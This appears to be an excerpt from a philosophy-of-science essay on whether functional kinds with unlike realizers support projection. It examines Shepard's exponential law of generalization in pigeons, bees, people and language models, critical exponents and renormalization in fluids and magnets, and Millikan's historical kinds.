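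Selection's blindness to structure does not create variety by itself, though. If there were only one way to form an image, selection would arrive at it anyway. Rosenberg's argument needs at least two solutions that mutation can reach, and it becomes stronger the more there are. There seem to be a great many at the level of cells. Weiskopf describes computer simulations of a three-cell circuit that drives part of a lobster's stomach, in which more than 450,000 combinations of cell and connection properties produced a suitable rhythm. But zoologists recognise only about ten basic optical designs for eyes. This supports Block's claim that we should expect more variation in the realizers than in the design.

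Rosenberg also criticizes Shapiro's reason for keeping functional kinds, which is that they group things that are useful to compare. For example, someone studying the camera eye might learn from the compound eye which features matter for seeing. Rosenberg answers that this makes "eye" a label for something that needs explaining, whereas defenders of the special sciences wanted kinds that explain things. He thinks these defenders will need a new account of explanation that doesn't require universal laws.

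### Kinds by degrees

Shapiro later worked with Thomas Polger on an account of that sort. In a 2016 book they accepted camera and compound eyes as a case of multiple realization, because they do the same job in relevantly different ways. But in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, they hold that such cases are fairly uncommon and that the special sciences don't depend on them. A science is justified, they say, if it provides causal explanations, and a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. An optician can explain a patient's blurred sight by the shape of the cornea, since changing the shape would change the blur. The explanation would be just as good if every eye used the same proteins.

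That convincingly explains why there are sciences other than physics, but it leaves open what we may infer from one system about another. The optician's explanation is correct for this patient whether or not octopuses ever have blurred sight for the same reason.

Block answers that question as he did the one about jade, by saying that being a kind is relative and comes in degrees. Asked whether a property is a kind, he would usually answer "Yes and no, to various degrees," whereas Fodor and Kim had both assumed that a property either is a kind or isn't. To predict how an octopus's eye focuses, we should class it with the eyes of fish, but to predict how its cells respond to light, we should class it with the eyes of bees. "Camera eye" is therefore a good kind in optics but a poor one in cell biology.

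Block also distinguishes projectible kinds from causal ones, which Kim had treated as the same. Designers give pens a point, a supply of ink and a convenient shape, so we can predict a good deal about a pen we haven't examined. It does not follow that being a pen causes anything beyond what its point and ink cause. If Block is right, pain might be projectible even if Kim's argument about causal powers is sound.

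Block claims that perception is a scientific kind with many realizers, because some findings about perception hold in creatures with very different brains. His main example is a curve, discovered by the psychologist Roger Shepard, that describes how readily animals extend what they have learned to similar cases. But he thinks Kim is probably right that there is no science of all possible perceivers. Whether there could be one depends on how tightly the laws of nature restrict the ways of making a mind, and Block says that we do not know.

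## Learning to generalize, one curve in pigeons, people and machines

The curve that Shepard proposed in 1987 describes generalization, the tendency to respond to a new thing as one has learned to respond to something similar. Block's illustration is a bowl of unfamiliar fruit. Someone who eats one and likes it will reach for another, and will probably choose one that looks much like the first. If d is the psychological distance between two things, the probability of generalizing from one to the other is roughly

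g(d) = e^(−d/k),

where k is a constant that reflects how widely the learner generalizes. Each further step of the same size multiplies the probability by the same factor. If it is a half at some distance, it is a quarter at twice that distance and an eighth at three times.

Pigeons' judgments of colours and people's judgments of Morse code both fit the curve. Block counts it as a D property and would expect to find it in the next evolved creature we examine, and even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

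### Distances from responses

Psychological distance differs from physical distance. Red and violet lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people generalize more between them than between either one and green, so a curve that falls steadily with the difference in wavelength cannot fit the data.

In *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, Shepard (1994) explains how he recovered the distances from behaviour. He started with a table of how often subjects gave each stimulus the response they had learned for each of the others. Suppose people call A "B" 20 per cent of the time, call B "A" 5 per cent of the time, and name each correctly 80 per cent of the time. Shepard's measure of generalization between A and B is the square root of (0.20 × 0.05)/(0.80 × 0.80), or 0.125. The measure evens out any preference subjects have for one of the answers.

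A computer then uses multidimensional scaling to place the stimuli as points in a space with as few dimensions as possible, so that pairs with more generalization lie closer together. The method uses only the rank order of the pairs, so it does not assume any particular shape for the curve relating generalization to distance. Ordering the 91 pairs of 14 colours tightly limits where the points can go. From human judgements of these colours, Shepard obtained a circle much like Newton's colour circle, and similarity fell almost exactly exponentially with distance across it. Data from pigeons that had learned to respond to one colour gave the same kind of curve, as did people's judgements of circle sizes, speech sounds and Morse code signals.

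If two stimuli differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on another, the distance between them is 5 units in a straight line (the Euclidean metric) or 7 units if the two differences are added (the city-block metric). The Euclidean metric suits dimensions that people perceive together, such as the lightness and saturation of a colour, and the city-block metric suits those they attend to separately, such as size and tilt.

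### Averaging over the unknown

Shepard also argued that a good learner ought to generalize in this way. Suppose a dog hears a tone and then gets food. Other tones probably signal food too, but the dog doesn't know where the range of such tones begins and ends. Shepard calls this range a consequential region. The dog's best estimate of the chance that a new tone signals food is the probability that a region containing the first tone also contains the new one.

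If the region is 4 semitones wide, a tone one semitone higher falls outside it only when the first tone lies within a semitone of the upper edge. The chance of that is a quarter, so the new tone signals food with probability 0.75. In general, if the region is s semitones wide, a tone d semitones higher signals food with probability (s − d)/s, or zero once d exceeds s. Now suppose the dog considers widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 semitones equally likely.

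| Distance in semitones | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 | Average | e^(−d/1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

For each width, the probability falls in a straight line. The average across widths falls steeply at first and then flattens, because the narrow regions drop out early and only the wide ones are left. It stays within 0.05 of an exponential curve, even though none of the inputs is exponential.

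The match is exact if the learner assumes as little as possible about the widths beyond their average, k. In that case the prior probability of a width s is proportional to e^(−s/k). A wide region is more likely than a narrow one to include the first tone, so after hearing it the learner should weight each width by s as well. Then

g(d) = ∫ (s/k²) e^(−s/k) × (s − d)/s ds = e^(−d/k),

with the integral running over all widths greater than d. Shepard found that other reasonable assumptions about the widths change the result very little. Any of them gives a curve that falls and flattens, since an average of such straight lines always does.

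The result depends on the learner not knowing the region's width. A dog that knew the region was 4 semitones wide should generalize along the straight line in the fourth column. Generalization also tightens as examples accumulate, according to an extension of Shepard's theory by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, which Peterson and Griffiths (2017) describe in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*. If the dog hears the same tone twice more before food, and these tones come at random from the region, narrow regions become much more probable, since a wide one would probably have produced more variety. The probability for a tone one semitone away drops from 0.53 to 0.14.

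The same theory also predicts that learners master a category faster when its members form one connected region than when non-members are scattered among them, and experiments on people support this. When the difference d between two stimuli is small, the time taken to notice it should be roughly proportional to 1/d, so halving the difference doubles the time. Measured times often fit this pattern. Godman asked for kinds whose members are alike in several respects, and learners of this sort seem to form such a kind.

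### Other routes to the exponential

In *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, Chater and Vitányi (2003) wanted a version of the law that covers sentences and stories, which are hard to represent as points in a space. They measure the distance between two items by the length of the shortest computer program that turns each into the other. A photograph and its negative are then very close, because a short program can swap black and white, although almost every point in the picture differs.

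Their proof applies to any system whose error rates a computer could calculate. One can describe an error by specifying the system and then naming the error in a code that gives common errors short names. An error with probability 1/8 has a 3-bit name. The shortest program that turns the right item into the wrong one cannot be longer than this whole description, and for almost all items it is not much shorter than the error's name. The probability of an error therefore falls exponentially with the length of that program, up to a constant factor.

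The constant is a serious weakness because it can be as large as 2 to the power of the number of bits needed to specify the system. If specifying a brain takes a million bits, the theorem allows enormous departures from the curve in any experiment with a few dozen stimuli. The theorem also covers systems that generalize badly. Chater and Vitányi point out that they are explaining why people confuse items, whereas Shepard's derivation addresses a harder question, why similar items tend to share properties. People can generalize between items without confusing them, as when they expect a green apple to taste like a red one.

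*Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (Sims 2018) also starts from confusion between stimuli. A sense organ can transmit only so much information, so some errors are inevitable, and some are worse than others. According to information theory, the best way to use a limited channel is to make the probability of an error fall exponentially with its severity.

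Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, argues that all this machinery is unnecessary. He claims that adding a constant to a perceptual scale should matter no more than switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. This requires f(x + a) to equal f(x) multiplied by a number that depends only on a, and the only smooth, falling curves that meet this condition are exponential. The mathematics is right, but the comparison with temperature scales does not support the premise. Someone who converts Celsius to Fahrenheit also changes the formula to match, and the same can be done with a bell curve. Distance also has a natural zero, where two stimuli are identical. Frank's condition amounts to assuming that each further step reduces generalization by the same proportion, which is what needs explaining.

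Optimality arguments don't all lead to the same curve, either. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) derives the best spacing for an animal's receptors when the animal cannot know in advance the scale of what it will meet. A system with that spacing would not generalize exponentially around a single stimulus.

### Bees, vegetables and bell curves

Honeybees are a good test because their brains and eyes are so unlike ours. Cheng (2000), in *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, tested how bees generalize about places near a landmark. The bees' responses followed Shepard's curve for distance from the landmark and for direction to it.

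Most tests have used between 10 and 20 simple stimuli. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, used photographs of 120 animals, 120 fruits and 120 vegetables. They took 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were and collected 390,819 new answers to questions such as how likely one animal is to have "enzyme X132" if another has it. The enzyme was made up so that nobody could rely on knowledge of biology. The table gives the percentage of the variation among pairs that each curve explained.

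| Photographs | Similarity, exponential | Similarity, straight line | Enzyme, exponential | Enzyme, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 85.4 | 78.4 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Fruits | 57.5 | 44.1 | 32.0 | 30.1 |
| Vegetables | 64.5 | 50.9 | 20.2 | 18.4 |

The exponential fits clearly better than the straight line for the similarity question but only slightly better for the enzyme question, which is closer to Shepard's theory. The answers about vegetables were so noisy that hardly any curve could have fitted them well. A quadratic curve, which also flattened with distance, fitted nearly as well as the exponential throughout. The study is therefore strong evidence that the curve bends as Shepard predicted, but weaker evidence that it is exactly exponential.

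Some experiments contradict the law. Nosofsky (1988), in *Reply to Ennis*, reported that his data on how people identify and categorize stimuli followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, and Chater and Vitányi acknowledge many such results. If generalization is a half at some distance, an exponential curve gives a quarter at twice that distance and a bell curve gives a sixteenth. A bell curve is also nearly flat at its peak, whereas a learner like the dog, which averages over regions with sharp edges, should generalize less as soon as the tone changes.

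Chater and Vitányi suggest that bell curves arise when the stimuli are hard to tell apart, because errors of perception blur the top of the curve, and that the exponential appears when people can easily see the difference. Staddon and Reid (1990), in *On the Dynamics of Generalization*, propose instead that a single process, in which activity spreads gradually between neighbouring stimuli, may produce both shapes. If Chater and Vitányi are right, the rounded top will disappear when the stimuli become easier to distinguish. If bell curves persist even then, Shepard's law is not universal.

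### Neural networks and language models

Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, simulated a small neural network with 20 input units, one for each of 20 stimuli such as tones. Each successive layer of hidden units responded to a wider range of stimuli. After training on the tenth stimulus, the network's response to the others fell exponentially with their distance from it. But Shepard and Kannappan had made the connections to the hidden units weaker by a fixed proportion at each layer, so the exponential came partly from their design. Gluck (1991), in *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning*, obtained a nearly exponential curve from a network of a different design, but its way of representing stimuli was equivalent to a special case of Shepard's theory. These simulations show that a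 network can implement the law, but they don't show that networks tend to follow it.

Engineers also build machines that don't follow this curve. A common type of classifier compares each new case with stored examples, weighting them by a bell curve, and can work very well. It is a narrow tool, so it does not refute Block, who was thinking of an all-purpose system.

Large language models come closer to what Block had in mind. Recent studies compare them with people, but they mostly examine which things a model treats as similar, not the shape of the generalization curve.

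- *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that one should expect models to generalize to similar sequences of tokens, the chunks of text they process, and not to similar meanings. It reports that simple token similarity predicted their generalization better than human notions of meaning did. It also notes that a classic fault, treating "good" and "bad" as nearly alike, has become rarer in larger models.
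- *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes experiments in which people readily extended a pattern on the basis of grammatical form alone. The models did consistently worse on passive sentences than on active ones, and the study concludes that they generalize through similarity of meaning when they succeed.
- *Bound by semanticity* (2025) gave three models lists of up to 100 people with their years of birth. All three were good at finding who was born in a given year. When asked who was born closest to a given year, none scored above 0.7. One model, Qwen, did well on short lists and deteriorated quickly, while another, Gemma, started near chance and deteriorated more slowly.

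The 2025 and 2026 papers on generalization reach different conclusions about whether tokens or meanings influence a model more, but both find that models do not generalize as people do. This is compatible with Shepard's law, because the distances in the law come from each system's own responses. A model might therefore follow the exponential curve perfectly while placing "good" next to "bad".

So even if Block is right about all-purpose AI, his prediction is of limited use. To predict how a model will treat a particular new case, we need to know where that case lies in the model's space, and we can't learn that from the curve. Similarly, a map of human colours wouldn't be enough to predict how a honeybee, which sees ultraviolet, will treat a new colour. The curve's shape may carry over between very different learners, while the arrangement of the space depends on each learner's senses and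 history.

A direct test would build the space from a model's own responses and then compare several curves. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) applies an exponential rule based on human ratings to language models. It also repeats the whole analysis with a bell curve, which is sensible because which curve fits people better depends on the type of stimulus.

### A law about learners or a theorem about a task

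Block admits that Shepard's law is unusual because it can be discovered by thought experiment, with little need for real experiments. He is stricter in a note about a different example, a rigid round peg one inch across that will not go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal, whatever the peg and board are made of. He says this is more a matter of mathematics than of empirical science. This raises the question of whether Shepard's law follows from probability theory in the way the peg result follows from geometry.

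Part of the law is certainly a theorem. Anyone who has to guess the extent of a region from one example, knowing only its average size, should generalize exponentially. Experiments with pigeons cannot make that more probable. (Millikan has a related complaint about generalizations that follow from the definition of a kind.) But the theorem doesn't imply anything about what pigeons actually do. They might have generalized along a straight line or not at all, and it took experiments to find out that they come close to the exponential curve.

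Those experiments are also evidence about animals nobody has tested. Natural selection favours animals that make good guesses about food and danger, but it does not always produce the best possible design. Finding the predicted curve in pigeons is evidence that selection can get close to the best design in this case, which makes it more likely that it has done so in bees. The induction rests on both animals facing the same problem, with one best solution that selection pushes them towards.

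Optimality can play this role only if the systems face the same task, something pushes each of them strongly enough towards doing it well, and the good solutions are alike. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, so someone who has seen only British roads cannot infer which side the French use from how well French traffic flows. Shepard's law meets this last condition well, because many different assumptions about the regions lead to nearly the same curve, so even a learner with poor assumptions should come close to it.

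It is unclear whether a language model meets the other conditions. It first learns to predict the next token of text from a vast number of examples, whereas Shepard's learner has met only one. Predicting text well may require something like Shepard's reasoning when an unfamiliar word first appears, but that argument depends on the training and needs checking for each training method. A pigeon's curve is therefore weaker evidence about a language model than about a bee.

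This answer creates a problem for defenders of the special sciences. The kind that supports the projection is something like "learner that estimates well from little evidence", whereas Block says it is perception. That kind excludes some perceivers and could include a computer program with no senses. The law also follows from probability theory together with facts about selection, so it is not an additional law of nature of the sort Fodor wanted. Block expects Kim to say that computer science is a branch of mathematics and not the science of a kind with many realizers. Kim could likewise say that the theorem belongs to mathematics and leave the facts about each species to that species' own psychology.

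But Kim's position has to change too. His argument about jade requires that evidence about one realizer have no bearing on another, but the pigeon experiments do bear on bees. If the pigeons had shown a straight line, we would have less reason to expect an exponential curve in bees. Kim could reply that the two brains must then be similar in the relevant respect, and so are not a heterogeneous disjunction. But the similarity lies in the problem both animals solve and in how well they solve it. If that is enough for projection, a kind can be projectible without a single physical mechanism.

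## Fluids and magnets, where physics explains why the differences do not matter

Natural selection can lead bees and pigeons to make the same good guesses. Neither selection nor training shapes carbon dioxide or iron fluoride, yet each follows the same law near its own critical temperature, with the same exponent. Physicists can also explain why the differences between the two substances do not affect the law, which is the kind of explanation Fodor admitted he could not give.

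### The same exponent

Heat water in a strong sealed vessel that holds both liquid and steam. The liquid expands as it warms, and the steam gets denser as the pressure rises. At 374°C and roughly 220 times atmospheric pressure, the two densities become equal and the boundary between liquid and steam disappears. This is water's critical point. For carbon dioxide it lies at only 31°C. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference in density follows the formula

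ρ(liquid) − ρ(vapour) ∝ t^β, where t = (T_c − T)/T_c.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and t is the distance from the critical temperature divided by the critical temperature, with temperatures measured from absolute zero.

In a uniaxial magnet, each atom acts as a tiny magnet that can point in only two directions along one axis. When the crystal is cold, most atoms point the same way. As it warms, the magnetization M shrinks, reaching zero at a critical temperature. Just below that temperature, M ∝ t^β, and β is again about 0.33.

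The exponent β describes how suddenly the density difference vanishes near the critical temperature. If β is 0.33, the difference halves when the temperature comes about eight times closer to its critical value. Barmatz, Hahn and colleagues (2007), in *Critical phenomena in microgravity*, trace the older theory to van der Waals in 1873 and note that it was later extended to solids. That theory gave an exponent of 1/2, so the difference would halve when the temperature came four times closer. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim showed that the measured curve has a different shape. Robert Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, reproduces Guggenheim's graph, in which the data for eight fluids fall on a single curve once each fluid's data are scaled by its own critical density and temperature.

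*Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* (Blöte, Luijten and Heringa, 1995) collected later measurements. The best theoretical value comes from *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024), which calculated two related exponents, ν = 0.629971 and η = 0.036298, from consistency conditions, without data on any substance. Since β = ν(1 + η)/2 in three dimensions, β should be 0.3264.

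| Substance | Type | Measured β | Gap from 0.3264, as a multiple of the stated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Fluid | 0.324 ± 0.002 | −1.2 |
| Ethane | Fluid | 0.327 ± 0.002 | +0.3 |
| Fluoroform | Fluid | 0.329 ± 0.001 | +2.6 |
| Hydrogen | Fluid | 0.326 ± 0.003 | −0.1 |
| Caesium | Fluid | 0.355 ± 0.010 | +2.9 |
| Iron fluoride | Magnet | 0.325 ± 0.002 | −0.7 |
| Dysprosium aluminium garnet | Magnet | 0.33 ± 0.01 | +0.4 |
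| Uranium phosphide | Magnet | 0.315 ± 0.015 | −0.8 |
| Manganese chloride | Magnet | 0.297 ± 0.003 | −9.8 |

(In iron fluoride, neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions, so experimenters measure the magnetization of one of the two interleaved sets of atoms.)

Six of the nine values agree well with the theory, and manganese chloride disagrees badly. Blöte and colleagues find it hard to trace the source of such discrepancies, though they say that some analyses ignored corrections that matter away from the critical point. Measurement is also difficult. Barmatz and colleagues explain that impurities distort the results in crystals, and that a fluid near its critical point compresses under its own weight, which is why some experiments have been done in orbit. One team even reported the old theory's exponents for the gas sulphur hexafluoride, while other measurements of the same gas agree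 with the modern value. Experimental error therefore probably explains some of the outliers, but a physicist who dismissed every discrepant result this way would no longer be testing the law.

Godman asked for kinds whose members are alike in several respects, and the members of this class share more than one exponent. The exponent α, which describes how sharply the heat capacity rises near the critical point, is 0.111 in both carbon dioxide and iron fluoride, and the simulations of Blöte and colleagues give 0.110. The exponents are not all independent, because theory links them so that any two determine the rest. Fluids and magnets can still differ in how quickly a sample settles after a disturbance, which depends more directly on the laws of motion.

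### How the details wash out

The explanation comes from a procedure called the renormalization group, which Kenneth Wilson completed in 1971, building on Leo Kadanoff's work in the 1960s. It is easiest to follow in the Ising model, a grid of arrows that each point up or down. Neighbouring arrows tend to point the same way, and heat disrupts this alignment. The grid can also represent a fluid if an up arrow means that a small cell contains a molecule and a down arrow means that the cell is empty.

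1. Group the arrows into blocks, and replace each block with one arrow that points the way most of its members do.
2. Shrink the picture until the new arrows are as close together as the old ones were.
3. Work out how strongly the new arrows must influence one another for the new grid to behave on a large scale as the old one did. This gives new values for the distance from the critical temperature and for every other parameter, such as the influence between arrows that are not immediate neighbours.
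4. Repeat.

Normally the picture soon becomes uniform. Near the critical point, however, it has patches of every size, with droplets inside bubbles inside larger droplets, so it looks much the same after each round. In a real fluid, these patches scatter light and turn the clear liquid milky.

If each block is two arrows wide, and so contains eight arrows, the exponents that Blöte and colleagues obtained mean that each round multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by 3.00 and the size of the most persistent other detail by 0.57. The table starts with a distance of 0.001 and a size of 1 for that detail.

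| Round | Distance from the critical temperature | Size of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Physicists call a parameter irrelevant if it shrinks like this. In a system exactly at its critical temperature, the distance stays at zero while the irrelevant details fade, and the grid approaches a fixed point, a state that further rounds do not change. Systems that approach the same fixed point form a universality class, even if they began with very different details.

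The exponent β also comes from the fixed point. Each round increases the magnetization, much as a party's narrow lead among voters becomes a wider lead in seats when each district elects one member. The factor is 1.43. A sample three times closer to its critical temperature therefore needs one more round to reach the same state, so its magnetization must have been 1.43 times smaller at the start. The power that turns 3.00 into 1.43 is

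β = log 1.43 / log 3.00 ≈ 0.33.

Both factors depend on the fixed point and not on the atoms, so every member of the class has the same β.

Blöte and colleagues tested this by simulating three grids. In the first, only neighbouring arrows influenced each other. In the second, arrows also influenced more distant ones, and in the third, an arrow could take the value zero. Order set in at different strengths of influence, 0.222, 0.128 and 0.393, but the exponent behind the factor of 3.00 was the same within the margin of error, at 1.589, 1.587 and 1.588.

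The procedure also shows where the law should weaken. A fluid that starts at a distance of 0.1 from the critical point is far from critical after two rounds, when about a third of the detail remains, so substances differ more from one another there. Physicists can work out in advance how far from the critical point their generalization will hold, whereas economists had to collect exceptions to Gresham's law one at a time.

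### Why iron is not like iron fluoride

Which fixed point a system approaches depends on very few features, which Barmatz and colleagues list as the number of spatial dimensions, the symmetry of the ordering and the range of the forces. Density and uniaxial magnetization both have the simplest symmetry, because a single number above or below some middle value describes the order in each. In iron, the atoms can point almost freely in any direction, so describing the order takes three numbers, and theory gives a β of about 0.37.

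Someone who wants to predict how iron fluoride loses its magnetization should therefore study carbon dioxide rather than iron. Kim's advice to rely on the classes that chemists base on microstructure is good for predicting the density of a mineral, but following it here would group the wrong substances together.

Dimension matters just as much. For a uniaxial magnet in two dimensions, β is exactly 1/8. *Universal Window for Two Dimensional Critical Exponents* (2008) surveys materials whose magnetism is confined to layers. Most measured values of β lie between 1/8 and 0.23, the theoretical value for magnets whose atoms can point in any direction within a plane.

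Two systems can have similar exponents and still belong to different classes. Using data from 1971, Batterman lists β as 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.359 for superfluid helium, and groups them together. But it takes two numbers to describe the order in superfluid helium, so Barmatz and colleagues put it in a different class, for which theory gives about 0.35. The early measurements were not precise enough to distinguish the two classes.

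### Batterman's answer to Fodor

Batterman argued in 2000 that this explanation solves Fodor's puzzle. According to *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014), he draws a general strategy from the textbook account of critical phenomena, which is to find reasons for ignoring the microscopic details of any particular system. He offers this strategy to explain how very different systems can realize the same property in the special sciences. On this view, universality is the physicists' name for multiple realization, and *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) agrees that the two ideas are essentially the same.

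Batterman uses rainbows to distinguish two questions. The first is why the bows in a particular rainbow are spaced as they are, which can be explained by the sizes and shapes of the raindrops that produced it. The second is why all rainbows have the same pattern although the drops differ. Answering it requires showing that the differences between the drops do not affect the pattern, and even a complete set of explanations of individual rainbows would not show this.

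This is a good objection to Kim's proposal that each species should have its own psychology, with its own reduction. Suppose physicists had separate theories of carbon dioxide and iron fluoride, and each correctly gave a β of 0.326. Anyone with only these two theories would see the match as a coincidence and would have no reason to expect the same value in ethane.

However, physicists projected the law before they could explain it. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* warns philosophers against thinking that the idea of universality began with the renormalization group, since earlier methods had some success in calculating exponents. After Guggenheim had plotted eight fluids, it was reasonable to expect a ninth to follow the curve. Renormalization added a reason to extend the prediction to some magnets but not to iron.

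### What carbon dioxide and iron fluoride share

Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger have objected that the explanation is more ordinary than Batterman suggests. They argue that fluids and uniaxial magnets behave alike because they have the same dimension and their order has the same symmetry. If so, they may not be a case of multiple realization, or at least not one that would trouble Kim.

Batterman accepts that fluids and magnets share these features but asks why these are the ones that matter. Unlike merely naming the symmetry, the renormalization argument shows that the symmetry is enough to fix β and that the strength of the forces between atoms has no effect on it.

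The two substances also probably do not share the symmetry from the start. In a uniaxial magnet with no outside field, reversing every atom leaves the energy unchanged. A fluid has no exact counterpart to this symmetry, because liquid and vapour are not mirror images of each other. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* notes that fluids therefore show small departures from the simple law that are absent in magnets. These departures fade as the critical point approaches. The shared symmetry is thus partly a result of the coarse-graining, and comparing the molecules with the magnetic atoms would not reveal it.

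Morita, in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, develops a similar point by comparing critical phenomena with the ideal gas law. Many different gases obey that law too, but physicists derive it by assuming that molecules take up no room and do not attract each other, which removes the differences between gases before the derivation begins. Near a critical point, the molecules interact strongly and their differences remain in the description, so physicists need the renormalization procedure to show which differences can be ignored. Morita concludes that universality alone does not settle whether a phenomenon is emergent or whether it is reducible. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) goes further, holding that what the members of the class share is defined only at the fixed point.

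### A physical explanation

The explanation uses only physics and mathematics, which seems to favour the reductionist. Franklin (2019) argues in *Universality Reduced* that if the reduction succeeds, Batterman's side must accept either that some cases of multiple realization are reducible or that universality is not a case of multiple realization.

Franklin then argues that it does succeed. Renormalization relies on the system looking the same at different scales, and this can be explained from below for a fluid. At the critical point, turning liquid into vapour takes no heat and the fluid becomes extremely easy to compress, so nothing stops a bubble from growing to any size. Batterman stresses that only an infinitely large system reaches a fixed point exactly. Franklin treats the infinity as an approximation, because a real fluid looks the same only over a limited range of scales, and the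 measured law requires no more than that. He concedes that the argument is heuristic and hard to make quantitative. He still prefers the renormalization explanation to a molecule-by-molecule account because it is simpler and applies more widely.

Franklin's argument is convincing, but it weakens Fodor's position more than it weakens the case for projection. Physics explains the shared law, as Loewer said it must. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) follows Sober in holding that reduction is compatible with multiple realization, and holds that it is compatible with universality too. One can therefore reduce the shared behaviour of fluids and magnets to physics and still project from one to the other. Kim thought we had to choose between reducing a functional kind and projecting it across unlike realizers, but in this case physicists do both.

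Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, argues that a science can be independent of physics to a greater or lesser degree. Fluids and magnets fit this view. Given the universality class, the chemistry of carbon dioxide is irrelevant to the critical exponent β, but it determines the critical temperature. We therefore cannot infer the critical temperature of iron fluoride from carbon dioxide's, which is 31°C.

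### Pendulums and nervous systems

Few special sciences have anything comparable to the renormalization argument for the Ising class, which requires very many similar parts, short-range forces and a temperature very close to a critical value. Nobody knows how to describe the range of possible nervous systems in such terms, or what procedure would turn a human brain and an octopus brain into the same simplified system. A psychologist can follow Batterman's general strategy and look for reasons to ignore the details, but the strategy doesn't supply those reasons.

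The strategy does not always require renormalization. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* reports Paul Mainwood's example of a pendulum, whose period does not depend on what the bob is made of, yet physicists do not call this universality. The reason is much simpler than in a critical fluid. The bob's weight and its resistance to acceleration are both proportional to its mass, so the mass cancels out. Similarly, the formula for the limit on how sharply an eye can see includes the width of the opening but nothing about cells. Shepard's derivation of his curve does not refer to neurons either, but it needs the further premise that the learner guesses well.

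Franklin adds that the reasons for irrelevance need not be the same in every system, as long as the differences do not matter. A general science of pain would not have to find one process that cancels out all the differences between brains, because the details of mammalian nerves might be unimportant to some law for one reason and the details of octopus nerves for another. But somebody would have to find both reasons, and the experiments on shocked rats and crayfish have only established that some of the behaviour is similar.

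### What Kim can keep

A successful explanation of why a generalization holds across different systems has to identify something they have in common. Kim can then object, as he could about pigeons and bees, that the systems never differed in the relevant respect. Polger's encyclopedia entry leaves room for the same objection, because it defines multiple realization as realization by "relevantly different" physical realizers.

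The reply protects Kim's claim only by making it nearly empty, much as his footnote defining heterogeneity did. If any difference that does not affect a law counts as irrelevant to it, then no law can hold over relevantly different realizers. We would need to know whether a finding about people applies to octopuses before deciding whether the two are heterogeneous.

Kim's claim has content if heterogeneity means a difference in mechanism. Molecules in a fluid cluster because of electrical attraction, while the atoms in a magnet line up because of a quantum effect between their electrons. These are different kinds of cause by any ordinary standard, yet measurements of either system are evidence about the other. On this reading Kim's claim is false, and so is the second of Godman's three claims, that a kind is projectible only if a single physical kind realizes it. One could rescue Godman's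 claim by counting "three-dimensional, with short-range forces and an order that one number describes" as a physical kind. But that kind includes some mixtures of soap and water as well as fluids and magnets, and its members hardly share the uniform mechanism Kim had in mind.

Kim can still demand a reason to project from one realizer to another. Shapiro's dilemma about shared mechanisms and dull laws does not remove that demand, and neither does pointing to a feature that the realizers share. One has to show that the shared feature is enough to produce the behaviour and that the remaining differences do not interfere. Physicists have shown this for the critical exponent β, but nobody has shown it for pain.

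Defenders of functional kinds also face a problem, because the explanation can change which things belong to the kind. Physicists started with magnets and fluids and ended with a class that excludes iron and includes soapy water. If someone finds out why unpredictable injury makes such different animals anxious, the resulting kind may exclude some creatures that feel pain and include others that feel nothing.

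## Species and religions, kinds held together by copying

The calculation that explains why carbon dioxide and iron fluoride share an exponent applies to any substance of the right sort, wherever it is, but no such calculation explains why cats are indifferent to sugar. Cats are alike mainly because they share ancestors, so generalizing about them is generalizing about one family on one planet. Ruth Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, argued that descent and copying are a ground of induction in their own right. She also concluded, against Fodor, that no single empirical psychology could cover every creature with a mind.

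### Two reasons for being alike

Millikan counts a class as a natural kind when the same reason explains why any two of its members are alike in many respects. Jade fails this test because jadeite and nephrite have their shared properties for different reasons.

In what she calls an eternal kind, the members are alike because they share a nature from which their other properties follow by natural law. A chemist who has measured the boiling point of one pure sample of diethyl ether has measured it for all of them, and would repeat the experiment only in case she had misread the thermometer.

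Members of a historical kind are alike because of their connections with one another. They may be copies of one another or of the same models, or they may have developed in the same continuing surroundings, and often both are true. In her *Reply to Boyd*, Millikan points out that one can know why a photocopy looks like the original without knowing what is on either page. Similarly, a biologist who knows only that two animals belong to one species can expect them to share organs and habits that nobody has yet studied.

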